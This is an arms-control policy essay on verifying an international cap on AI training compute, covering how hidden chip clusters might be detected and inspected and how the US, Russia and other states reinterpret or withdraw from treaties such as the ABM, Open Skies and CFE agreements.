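The most detailed text for limiting AI training is Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. No government has adopted their draft, and they concede that the political will for it does not exist. It would set these limits, using Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit of computing capacity:

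| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| A cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ceiling is low, at about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. Armed forces get no general exemption, because each state promises both to stay within the ceiling itself and to stop companies from exceeding it. A technical body could authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe. But an Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would oversee that body, and either country could veto its decisions.

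For a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. States would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities. They would give the technical body a register of the chips, with serial numbers where available, update it at least every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. If inspectors could not establish what a facility's chips were doing, the facility would have to switch them off.

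Scher and colleagues also plan for states that withdraw. A state might join, build up its chip industry with the other parties' help and then leave. The Council would therefore have to weigh the risk of the buyer withdrawing, and reach consensus, before chip-making equipment could be sold. It could also cap the number of AI chips produced each year, so that no state could stockpile them for a quick start after leaving. But existing chips would stay in the same country, either where they are or at other sites, so a state that left would have them from the first day. Scher and colleagues considered having the chips destroyed, which might lengthen a violator's preparations to a decade or more, but decided that this would sacrifice too much permitted use.

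### How long a hidden run would take

An H100 training a model does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 chips, it would take just under three days. The last two columns of the table draw on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines what such sites look like if nobody tries to hide them.

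| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 16 kilowatts | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 9½ months | 0.1 megawatts | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 megawatt | Cooling equipment like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 megawatts | A cooling plant far too big for the building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 megawatts or more | A major industrial site |

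Scher and colleagues estimate two years for 16 chips, not five, because they assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that they run at half their theoretical speed. Even two years is slow enough to discourage most violators if training methods do not improve, but the draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year. After three years, the same ability would take a twenty-seventh of the computation, and 16 chips could reach in about 67 days the ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training. A few researchers in a classified laboratory could undermine the limit without a large cluster, and they would be much harder to find than 10,000 chips.

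Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, ran long enough for one of its directors to defect. A ministry with 10,000 hidden chips could complete a forbidden training run in a few days, which leaves little time for anyone to expose it. The finished model would also be easy to hide, since 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes and fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. The other parties therefore need to find the cluster while the ministry is still buying chips and installing the cooling.

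### Finding an undeclared cluster

The best records of AI chips come from their sale. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million are counted in China's total but have no known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has located the facilities that house only 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

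Satellites can find large data centres. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Cooling equipment is the main outward difference between a data centre and other buildings. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres, but a cooling tower could make a building that small conspicuous, because only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. A military could instead put the cluster inside a large factory, where a cooling tower would attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

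Electricity records are less conclusive. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw that much (a range given with 70 per cent confidence), and so do many smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The armed forces may not need the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and says the reactors of some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so a state may be able to generate the power covertly. A state might also hide a data centre on the seabed, although *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build there on the scale that frontier training requires.

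People may detect violations that instruments miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews as highly feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests checking suppliers' records, since a data centre needs many specialised parts besides chips, and checking building plans for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors already do. The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them and their families asylum. These measures would work best against companies. Scher and colleagues admit that foreign intelligence may be unable to detect secret work inside military facilities. Insiders can also come forward late, as Pasechnik did when he defected seventeen years after his government signed the convention.

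There appears to be no published estimate of the overall probability that these methods would find a hidden cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that sites with 10,000 H100s or more are mostly detectable if nobody conceals them, and that concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 cannot be ruled out. Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had an independent 50% chance of finding a site, it would escape all three one time in eight. But a guarded base with its own reactor and a resident workforce is harder to detect by any of them, so it would escape more often.

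A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals with ceilings between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A hidden cluster with 10,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and a violator who wanted to get there faster would have to build a much larger and more visible cluster. But a ceiling of 10²⁷ would also let everyone lawfully train models with a thousand times as much computation as a ceiling of 10²⁴.

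### Inspecting classified computers

Suppose satellites find a large cooling plant on an air base, and the defence ministry says the computers there analyse radar signals. A foreign inspector would want to see what the computers are running, but the ministry has good reasons to refuse. The software may reveal how the air force picks its targets, and the data may reveal what its sensors can detect and who its informants are. The layout would show an enemy what to bomb or where to break in, and an inspector with access to the machines might leave a device behind. A ministry that complies with the agreement has these reasons too, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

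The draft agreement covers such sites but allows lighter checks. Sensitive facilities could have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during visits. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, but insist that somebody must still verify that these organisations' computers are not doing dangerous work. They concede that other parties might consider the special treatment unfair.

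Inspectors could start by monitoring data centres from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving a former missile factory, but not enter it. At a data centre, they could measure power use, heat and network traffic. These measurements would show how heavily the chips were being used, but probably would not reliably show whether they were training a new model or running an old one.

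A more promising method is to restrict the cables between the chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If the base had only slow cables, it could keep using its existing models, and inspectors would check the wiring instead of the software. However, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less bandwidth are making limits harder to enforce.

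In the most thorough check, the ministry logs what its chips do, and inspectors repeat a sample of the work to see whether the results match the log. Normally the inspectors would need the code and data for this. To protect secrets, a sealed computer on the base could repeat the work instead and report only "match" or "no match". The ministry would have to trust that the sealed computer leaked nothing, and the inspectors would have to trust that the ministry had not rigged it. Researchers have also proposed cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show what it trained without handing over the model. If none of this satisfies the inspectors, the ministry can switch the chips off and let them confirm it, which protects its secrets but leaves it unable to use its computers.

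Much of this is untested. The draft relies on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips with built-in monitoring secure enough to withstand a state secretly trying to defeat it. More than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. They expect that the owners of today's chips could bypass remote monitoring. There appears to be no public trial in which foreign inspectors confirmed that a classified military cluster was not training a forbidden model while what it was doing stayed secret from them.

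The draft's rules for challenge inspections, which a party can request at a suspected site, are weaker still. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even under that rule, no state appears ever to have requested one.

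If the Council did agree, the inspected state would have 24 hours to open the site. In that time it could erase the logs, but it could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed. Other parties' officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, though the item they were looking for could be as small as a matchbox. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in each country. If a country had 400 plausible sites and one hid a cluster, inspecting 20 at random would have a 5 per cent chance of finding it, so the inspectors would need intelligence that pointed to the right site.

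Negotiators could drop the veto, but defence ministries would then demand firmer protection for their secrets, and nobody can yet show that such protection works. The two governments could first test the sealed computer and the slow cables on an unclassified military cluster, such as one that plans supply routes. If the methods failed there, neither side would have revealed much, and both would know before signing that the agreement could not rely on them.

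## Reinterpretation and withdrawal under American law

A defence department can develop a forbidden weapon openly if its government reinterprets the treaty to allow it or withdraws from the treaty. The Pentagon tried both approaches with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. From 1985 its civilian leaders pressed for a new interpretation that would let them test weapons such as lasers in space. Congress refused to pay for such tests, and in 1993 a new administration abandoned the interpretation. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal, and Congress did nothing to stop him.

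### Two readings of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty kept the United States and the Soviet Union from building national defences against each other's missiles. Article III let each side deploy a few interceptors, launchers and radars at fixed sites on land. Article V banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars.

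Agreed Statement D, which the negotiators attached to the treaty, covered weapons that nobody had built yet. The text kept by the Federation of American Scientists refers to systems "based on other physical principles", and lasers were the usual example. If either side created such a system, the two sides would have to discuss and agree on specific limits.

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. His administration at first told Congress and the allies that Article V also applied to new technologies. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the testing and development of systems using new physical concepts, and ruled out only their deployment. Five days later, in *Memorandum From the President's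 Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that officials had found this reading while examining the treaty's limits on SDI research.

Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and his civilian officials supported the new reading most strongly. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, studied the negotiating record and endorsed it. The two readings differed mainly on whether they allowed tests outside fixed land sites.

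| Activity | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a laser at a fixed site on land | Allowed | Allowed |
| Testing a laser on a satellite | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Testing a rocket interceptor on a satellite | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless its technology counts as a new physical principle |
| Deploying a laser anywhere | Forbidden without a further agreement | Forbidden without a further agreement |

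Supporters of the broad reading argued that the narrow one made Statement D pointless, because the negotiators had no reason to add a separate statement about lasers if the treaty's articles already covered them. The CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) contains a version of this argument. But Statement D also has a function under the narrow reading. Article III listed only interceptors, launchers and radars, so somebody might have claimed that it left lasers at fixed land sites unregulated, and Statement D ruled out that claim. The word "currently" in Article II also suggests that the negotiators expected the components to change.

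The negotiating record gave the broad reading better support. The day after McFarlane's broadcast, Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control and had helped negotiate the treaty, sent him a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, in which he called the legal question ambiguous. Nitze wrote that the United States had wanted strict controls on future systems, but the Soviet Union had resisted and reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment alone. If the Soviet Union had never agreed to limit testing, the United States arguably had not bound itself to do so either.

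By 1985, however, the Soviet Union insisted that it had agreed to the narrow reading. According to an American official's summary in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Soviet negotiators held that Article V banned every system outside the permitted kinds, and that Statement D could not authorise what Article V prohibited. Both governments had followed the narrow reading since 1972, and such practice is evidence of what a treaty means. On balance, the narrow reading seems stronger, mainly because the Soviet Union accepted it and wanted to keep it.

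Nitze also thought the new reading was unwise. The old reading already allowed the planned five-year, $26 billion research programme, and the new one would weaken the American complaint about the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. Another agreed statement allowed large radars for tracking objects in space, and Washington's case against the Krasnoyarsk radar depended on the purpose of the treaty as a whole. If American lawyers read Statement D in isolation, Soviet lawyers could do the same with the statement on radars. Nitze reported that Weinberger's office was nevertheless "strongly in favor" of asserting the new freedom at once.

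A limit on AI training could lead to the same dispute. If a treaty described training by the methods of 2026, a defence department might argue that a method from 2029 fell outside it. Negotiators could reduce this risk by stating in the treaty that the limit covers later methods, and that nobody may use a new one above the limit until the parties have agreed how to count it.

### Why the Pentagon could not use the broad reading

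The Soviet Union, several NATO allies and Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, objected to McFarlane's statement. Later that October, Secretary of State George Shultz announced that the United States considered the broad reading fully justified but would keep to the narrow one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*. Reagan had settled this policy in a White House directive of 11 October 1985, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program*.

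Weinberger needed the president's permission to plan tests under the broad reading, and he repeatedly asked for it. His office called this reading the "legally correct interpretation". In a note of autumn 1986, printed with Ikle (1986), *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy*, he urged rejecting any option that would tighten the treaty's restrictions or define what SDI research could not include. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* record him asking Reagan to decide that "we can immediately restructure the SDI program" to follow the broad reading. His office wanted to begin deploying defences as early as 1993 and estimated the cost at $32 billion to $60 billion.

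The narrow reading did keep the Pentagon from running a test it wanted. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* record Weinberger's complaint that Delta 181, a space experiment, had been meant to intercept its target but was "now redesigned to miss".

Sam Nunn, who became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1987, reviewed the dispute and presented his findings in Senate speeches that March. He examined what the Nixon administration had told senators in 1972, how the two governments had behaved since then, and the secret negotiating record, and concluded that the narrow reading was correct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, Nunn relied heavily on the ratification record. Sofaer admitted that some of Nixon's officials had implied the narrow reading in 1972, but thought the text and the negotiations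 mattered more.

Sofaer and Nunn were partly answering different questions. Sofaer asked what the two governments had agreed with each other, and American testimony to the Senate cannot by itself bind Moscow. Nunn was also concerned with what the Senate had approved. If a later president may disregard the explanation senators received, they can consent to one treaty and find the country carrying out another. Sofaer's side could reply that Nunn's rule might hold the United States to limits that the other party never accepted, but the Soviet Union was demanding the same limits, which made this objection much weaker.

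Nunn's committee wrote a restriction on testing into the annual defence bill, and Republican senators delayed the bill for months. The compromise that Congress passed in late 1987 limited SDI money to the tests that the Pentagon had described in a report that April, all of which fitted the narrow reading. It did not choose between the readings, so Reagan could sign it without giving up his legal position, but Weinberger's successors had no money for other tests. Congress renewed similar limits in later years.

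Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. The Senate approved it in May 1988, by 93 votes to 5, and attached a condition to limit later reinterpretation. The government had to follow the understanding that the president and the Senate shared when the Senate gave its consent, as shown by the treaty's text and the administration's authoritative statements. Any different reading would need the Senate's approval or a new law. Reagan ratified the treaty but wrote to the Senate that he did not accept that the condition could reduce his constitutional powers.

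In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty was correct. The broad reading had been an official legal position for nearly eight years, but the United States does not appear to have conducted any test that depended on it.

Three years later Congress and the president were quarrelling over the treaty with their positions reversed. Clinton wanted to preserve it while building defences against shorter-range missiles, so his negotiators tried to agree with Russia on which defences the treaty limited. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, defences with interceptors slower than 3 kilometres a second would escape the limits if nobody tested them against targets that flew faster than 5 kilometres a second or further than 3,500 kilometres. Spring (1997), in *The Senate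 Should Block the White House's End Run*, cites a 1994 law to argue that Clinton needed the Senate's consent for such changes. Clinton signed the agreements in 1997 and promised to submit some of them to the Senate, but he never did.

Bush needed neither reading, because he withdrew from the treaty. It let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. In October 2001 Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced that the Pentagon had put off missile-tracking tests that might break the treaty, which supported the case for leaving. Bush gave notice on 13 December because the treaty constrained the testing of missile defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Only one senator spoke about the withdrawal on the Senate floor that day, the Arms Control Association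 reported. Another senator, Russ Feingold, had tried to open a debate earlier in June and failed.

### Making an agreement that limits the armed forces

A president who wants to bind the United States can use a treaty, an executive agreement made on his own authority, or an agreement that Congress approves by statute. A statute needs only ordinary majorities in both houses, but like a treaty it gives the Joint Chiefs a chance to bargain publicly over their support.

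Congress has limited how the United States can commit to arms control. Section 2573(b) of title 22 of the U.S. Code (*Policy formulation*) forbids action under any act of Congress that would oblige the United States to "reduce or limit the Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner", except by treaty or with further legislation. The rule dates from a 1961 law. Both routes have precedents from 1972, when Nixon submitted the ABM agreement as a treaty and the interim agreement on offensive missiles for approval by joint resolution.

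Whether a limit on AI training would fall under this section depends on whom it binds. Suppose the president agrees with China that no American company will use more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. The agreement limits companies rather than the armed forces, although the forces might lose access to models they wanted to buy. The president would probably need a statute anyway to enforce the limit against companies.

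If the ceiling also binds the Pentagon, the section very likely applies, because it covers limits on the armed forces as well as on armaments, and a ban on training their own frontier models is such a limit. A lawyer could plausibly argue that a model that drafts letters is not an armament, but the ban would still limit the armed forces. The Pentagon would struggle to deny that the limit was militarily significant after describing AI as decisive in future wars. A ceiling far above anything the department planned to train might fall outside the section for lack of military significance, at least for a few years.

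The wording gives the president two ways to avoid the section. It restricts action "pursuant to this chapter or any other Act", so he could claim to be acting under the constitution alone. It also concerns obligations, so it does not apply to a political commitment. No court appears to have decided how the section applies to AI, and the Justice Department does not appear to have published an opinion on it.

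The Case–Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the government to send Congress the texts of binding agreements. Since September 2023 an amended version has also covered political commitments, or non-binding instruments, that could significantly affect foreign policy or whose text the leaders of the foreign affairs committees request. The State Department must report them monthly. But the amendment exempts non-binding instruments that the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies conclude under their own authorities. The State Department might therefore have no duty to report a non-binding memorandum on testing military AI if the Pentagon signed it with a foreign defence ministry, though it would probably have to report the same memorandum if diplomats signed it. It is unclear whether an oral exchange such as the Shenzhen understanding counts as an "instrument".

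### Ending one

The constitution explains how to make a treaty but not how to end one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how the practice changed. In the nineteenth century Congress usually authorised or ordered the president to give notice, or approved it afterwards. President William McKinley's administration was the first to end treaty obligations without Congress, terminating parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland in 1899. By the later twentieth century presidents normally ended treaties without Congress.

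In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either party to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A district judge ruled that Carter needed the approval of either two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. The appeals court reversed that ruling. According to its opinion, published by Justia, it decided the case on the merits because no majority of its judges would dismiss it on other grounds. In December 1979 the Supreme Court threw out the appeals court's judgment and ordered the suit dismissed.

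Goldwater v. Carter did not establish that a president may end a treaty alone. Four justices thought the dispute was a political question, meaning one for the president and Congress to resolve without the courts. Justice Lewis Powell agreed to dismiss the case only because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. If Congress had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide the dispute.

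Thirty-two members of the House, led by Dennis Kucinich, tried again over the ABM Treaty. In *Kucinich v. Bush*, they sued Bush and other officials, including Rumsfeld. They argued that a treaty is part of the supreme law of the land, so Bush could not cancel it without Congress, just as he could not repeal a statute. Judge John Bates dismissed the suit on 30 December 2002, more than six months after the treaty had ended. He held that the members had suffered no personal injury that entitled them to sue, and that withdrawal was a political question as long as Congress as a body had not objected. The members did not appeal.

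Congress did assert itself before the next large dispute, which was over the Open Skies Treaty. Under the treaty, which entered into force in 2002, 34 states let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. American military leaders had complained about it for years. General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said there was a "compelling" argument that Russia gained more from the flights than the United States did, and the head of Strategic Command said the flights created vulnerabilities. In December 2019 Congress required the secretaries of defence and state to notify it at least 120 days before the government gave notice of withdrawal, and to certify that leaving served national security and that they had consulted the other parties.

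The certificate did little to protect the treaty, because the secretaries who had to sign it already supported withdrawal. *When Can the President Withdraw From the Open Skies Treaty?* (Anderson and Vaddi, 2020) reports that Defence Secretary Mark Esper and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had agreed in early April 2020 to begin withdrawing. The 120-day wait was a greater obstacle, but President Donald Trump ignored it. The government notified the other parties on 22 May, the same day the secretaries sent Congress their certificate. *Engel and Smith Cite Violation of Section 1234 of NDAA* (Schoenberger) records that the chairmen of two House committees immediately protested that this broke the law.

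Waiting 120 days could have changed the outcome. Trump would have had to wait until 19 September to notify the other parties, and the treaty's six-month notice period would have run until at least 19 March 2021. By then Joe Biden was president, and he could have revoked the notice before it took effect. Instead, the withdrawal became final on 22 November 2020. The Justice Department released its full legal reasoning the following month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *OLC*.

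### Whether Congress can keep the country in a treaty

In *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020), the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the president has exclusive power to withdraw from a treaty, and that Congress therefore cannot even delay a withdrawal. The office advises the executive branch, whose departments normally treat its legal opinions as binding, but courts and Congress need not follow them.

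The office argued that the president controls diplomacy, since only he speaks for the country to other governments, and that a notice of withdrawal is a diplomatic message. In 2015 the Supreme Court held in Zivotofsky v. Kerry that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise, because the nation must speak with one voice, and the office applied the same logic to leaving treaties. It also relied on history. Congress has sometimes ordered presidents to end treaties, and some obeyed, but the office knew of no treaty that Congress had kept in force against a president's wishes.

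The case for Congress starts with the fact that a president cannot enter a treaty without the Senate, so it would be odd if the constitution gave the legislature no say in leaving one. Congress also has its own powers over war, commerce and the armed forces. American courts view a president's power as weakest when he acts against a statute, and they are cautious about any claim that he alone controls the subject. In Zivotofsky the Supreme Court confined its ruling to the recognition of foreign states and rejected a general presidential power over foreign affairs. Congress had hardly ever tried to keep a president in a treaty, so the lack of examples proves little.

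Nearly everyone agrees that the president delivers the notice of withdrawal, but who decides to withdraw is disputed. The office's opinion moves rather quickly from the power to give notice to the power to decide. The argument for exclusive presidential power looks weakest in the Open Skies case, because a law requiring four months' warning leaves the final choice with the president. A law forbidding withdrawal interferes with him much more.

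Congress passed a law of that kind in 2023. It forbids the president to withdraw from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and bars funding for an unauthorised withdrawal. Because Congress has now taken the formal action that Powell wanted, a court would find it harder to call a withdrawal from NATO a political question. A plaintiff would still need standing. An early Senate version would have helped by creating a procedure for authorising suits on behalf of either chamber, but the final law omits it. Executive Functions' *Can Trump Defy Congress and Pull Out of the North Atlantic Treaty?*, by a former lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, predicts that the office will advise Trump that he can disregard the law.

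In practice the president has the advantage. He can act in a day, while a lawsuit may take longer than the notice period. Other governments would probably accept his notice, since they have no general duty to study American law. His critics would need a suitable plaintiff to get a court ruling on the merits. No court stopped Trump's first administration from leaving major agreements. It left at least twelve, including five treaties that the Senate had approved, according to *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023).

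Senators who wanted to protect a treaty on military AI could make their consent to it conditional on Senate approval of any withdrawal. The appeals court in Goldwater left open whether this would work. The Office of Legal Counsel called a similar proposal unconstitutional in 1979, so a president who wanted to leave could cite that opinion. But he would have ratified the treaty knowing the condition, which would weaken his objection.

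### What the defence secretary can do alone

The secretary of defence cannot end an international agreement alone. He can advise the president to leave it and tell Congress that the agreement harms the forces. He can certify facts when a statute requires it, as Esper did. Within the law and the president's policy, he can issue directives, such as the one on autonomous weapons, and choose which weapons to develop and test. His department also reviews its own programmes for compliance with arms control agreements, so its lawyers are usually the first to decide whether a doubtful test complies.

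A defence secretary needs the president to adopt a new reading of a treaty as the US position, to give notice of withdrawal or to accept a new limit. He needs Congress for money, for any authority existing law does not give him, and for changes to the law. Weinberger had the lawyers and the programme he wanted, but for two years he could not get Reagan's permission to use the broad reading of the ABM Treaty, and after that Congress withheld the money.

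Under a limit on AI training, a defence secretary could order a run just below the ceiling and keep enough chips ready for a larger one. If the secretary's lawyers found a new meaning for "training" that allowed the larger run, he could not lawfully order it unless the president accepted that meaning. Congress could then refuse to pay for the run, as it did with tests in space in 1987. This check might be weaker for AI, because a test in space needed its own rocket and a line in the budget, whereas a forbidden training run might use chips that Congress had already paid for for another purpose. To get the same control, Congress would have to restrict what the department does with its computers as well as how many it buys.

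The table shows who can formally end each kind of agreement for the United States.

| Legal form | Who can end it | How fast | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral understanding or political commitment | The president, or officials acting for him | At once | None in court; Congress can hold hearings or pass a law |
| Executive agreement | The president | After any notice period in the text | Very little; Congress must receive the text when the agreement is made, but has no vote on ending it |
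| Agreement approved by statute | The president, according to a Justice Department opinion of 2018 on the North American trade agreement | After the notice period, six months in that case | Congress can repeal or keep the statute that carries it out |
| Treaty, with no law on withdrawal | The president in practice | Six months for the ABM Treaty, a year for the Taiwan treaty | Courts have dismissed the suits without settling who has the power |
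| Treaty, with a law requiring advance warning to Congress | The president, who may ignore the warning period, as in 2020 | Ten months for Open Skies if he had obeyed, six as it happened | No court has ruled on such a law |
| Treaty, with a law against withdrawal, as for NATO | Disputed between the president and Congress | A year after notice | Courts are more likely to hear a suit, if somebody has standing |

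## Withdrawal in Russia, China and Europe

In *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer writes that an American president can in practice leave a treaty without Congress, and that executives in other countries usually act alone too. But in Russia, China and the five European states that left the landmine ban in 2025 and 2026, the legislature must by law vote before the state can leave an important treaty. The vote protects a treaty only if some legislators are willing to vote against leaving.

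| | Who may propose exit | Who decides | Who could stop it | Formal part of the defence ministry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Foreign ministry, through the president; members of parliament | Parliament, in a law that the president signs | Parliament | The foreign ministry may seek its agreement |
| China | Foreign ministry, or another department together with it | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | The Standing Committee | Can end lesser agreements made in its own name |
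| Britain | Any minister | The government | Parliament, by passing a law; courts, if exit would change domestic law | None |
| Baltic states, Finland, Poland | The government | Parliament, with the president's signature | Parliament | Advises |
| South Africa | The government | The government, once parliament approves | Parliament and the courts | None |

### Russia and the conventional forces treaty

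As enacted, Russia's law on international treaties, *О международных договорах Российской Федерации* (1995), requires a federal law both to ratify an arms control treaty and to leave one. The foreign ministry sends the president a proposal to withdraw, either alone or with the agreement of other ministries. The president then sends a bill to the Duma, the lower house of parliament. If the Duma passes it, the upper house must consider it before the president signs.

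The defence ministry may propose that Russia conclude a treaty in its field, if the foreign ministry agrees, but the law gives it no similar right to propose leaving one. Either chamber of parliament, the prosecutor general and the central bank can recommend withdrawal, but the General Staff cannot. The defence ministry's best formal route is to accuse another party of a violation, because it may then join the foreign ministry in proposing a response to the president. In practice a Russian defence minister can talk directly to the president, so the lack of a formal right probably matters little to him.

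In urgent cases, Russia's president can suspend a treaty alone. He must immediately inform both chambers of parliament and send the Duma a bill. If the Duma rejects the bill, Russia must immediately resume complying with the treaty. The Constitutional Court can examine treaties that have not yet taken effect, but the law contains no explicit power for it to review a withdrawal.

In 2007 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. The Soviet high command had tried to exempt its naval units from the treaty in 1990, but by 2007 the army's main grievance was the treaty's extra limits on forces near Russia's northern and southern borders. According to Rosa Hernández (2023), in *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, Russia had since 1994 kept more heavy weapons in the Caucasus than the treaty allowed. Putin first announced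 a "moratorium" on the treaty in April 2007. Felgenhauer (2015), in *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*, writes that this proved legally impossible, presumably because the law provides only for ending or suspending a treaty. In July Putin decreed a suspension that would take effect in December, after 150 days, the same notice that the treaty requires for withdrawal.

The Duma voted unanimously to back Putin on 7 November, which SpaceWar's *Russian parliament votes freeze on CFE treaty* (2007) describes as confirming a decision he had already announced. General Yuri Baluyevsky, chief of the General Staff, told the deputies before the vote that the border limits were discriminatory and "must be cancelled", according to Dawn's *Russia suspends Cold War arms treaty*. He also complained that the treaty let the United States constantly monitor Russian troops. When the upper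 house voted nine days later, again unanimously, he told its members that suspension was a correct and logical step, according to RFE/RL's *Russia's Upper House Backs Suspension Of CFE Treaty* (2007). Unlike the American generals who testify before a ratification vote, Baluyevsky was defending a decision the president had taken four months earlier.

Russian law allowed the suspension, but this did not justify it under international law, and the treaty provides only for withdrawal. An American official told Rosa Hernández that Russia had acted "without a valid legal basis". Suspension still gave the General Staff most of what it would have gained from withdrawal, since Russia stopped accepting inspections and observing the treaty's limits. Russia's diplomats kept attending the treaty's consultative group until 2015. Felgenhauer suspects that the Kremlin mainly wanted to end the inspections,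 which might have revealed preparations for Russia's invasion of Georgia less than nine months later. The timing is consistent with this, but he cites no internal document.

Russia formally left the treaty in 2023. On 10 May Putin signed a decree appointing Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov to present the matter to parliament, according to The Express Tribune's *Putin signs decree terminating arms treaty with NATO* (2023). Six days later the Duma voted unanimously to leave, under an expedited procedure. OSW's *A futile gesture* (2023) reports that Andrei Kartapolov, the chairman of the Duma's defence committee, accused NATO countries of exceeding the treaty's limits. Kartapolov is a general and a former deputy defence minister. By law the decision belonged to parliament, but according to a Russian statement on the OSCE website, Putin "has taken the decision" and the Duma "endorsed" the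 act.

Putin had suspended New START even faster that February. He announced the decision on the 21st, and both chambers passed the law the next day. Under the law, the president decides whether Russia resumes compliance.

Russian legislators have sometimes tried to secure a larger role. According to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists, the bill to ratify START II, a 1993 treaty on nuclear missiles, required the president to consult both chambers of parliament before making decisions about the treaty in an emergency, though he only had to take the results "into account".

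### The test ban ratification

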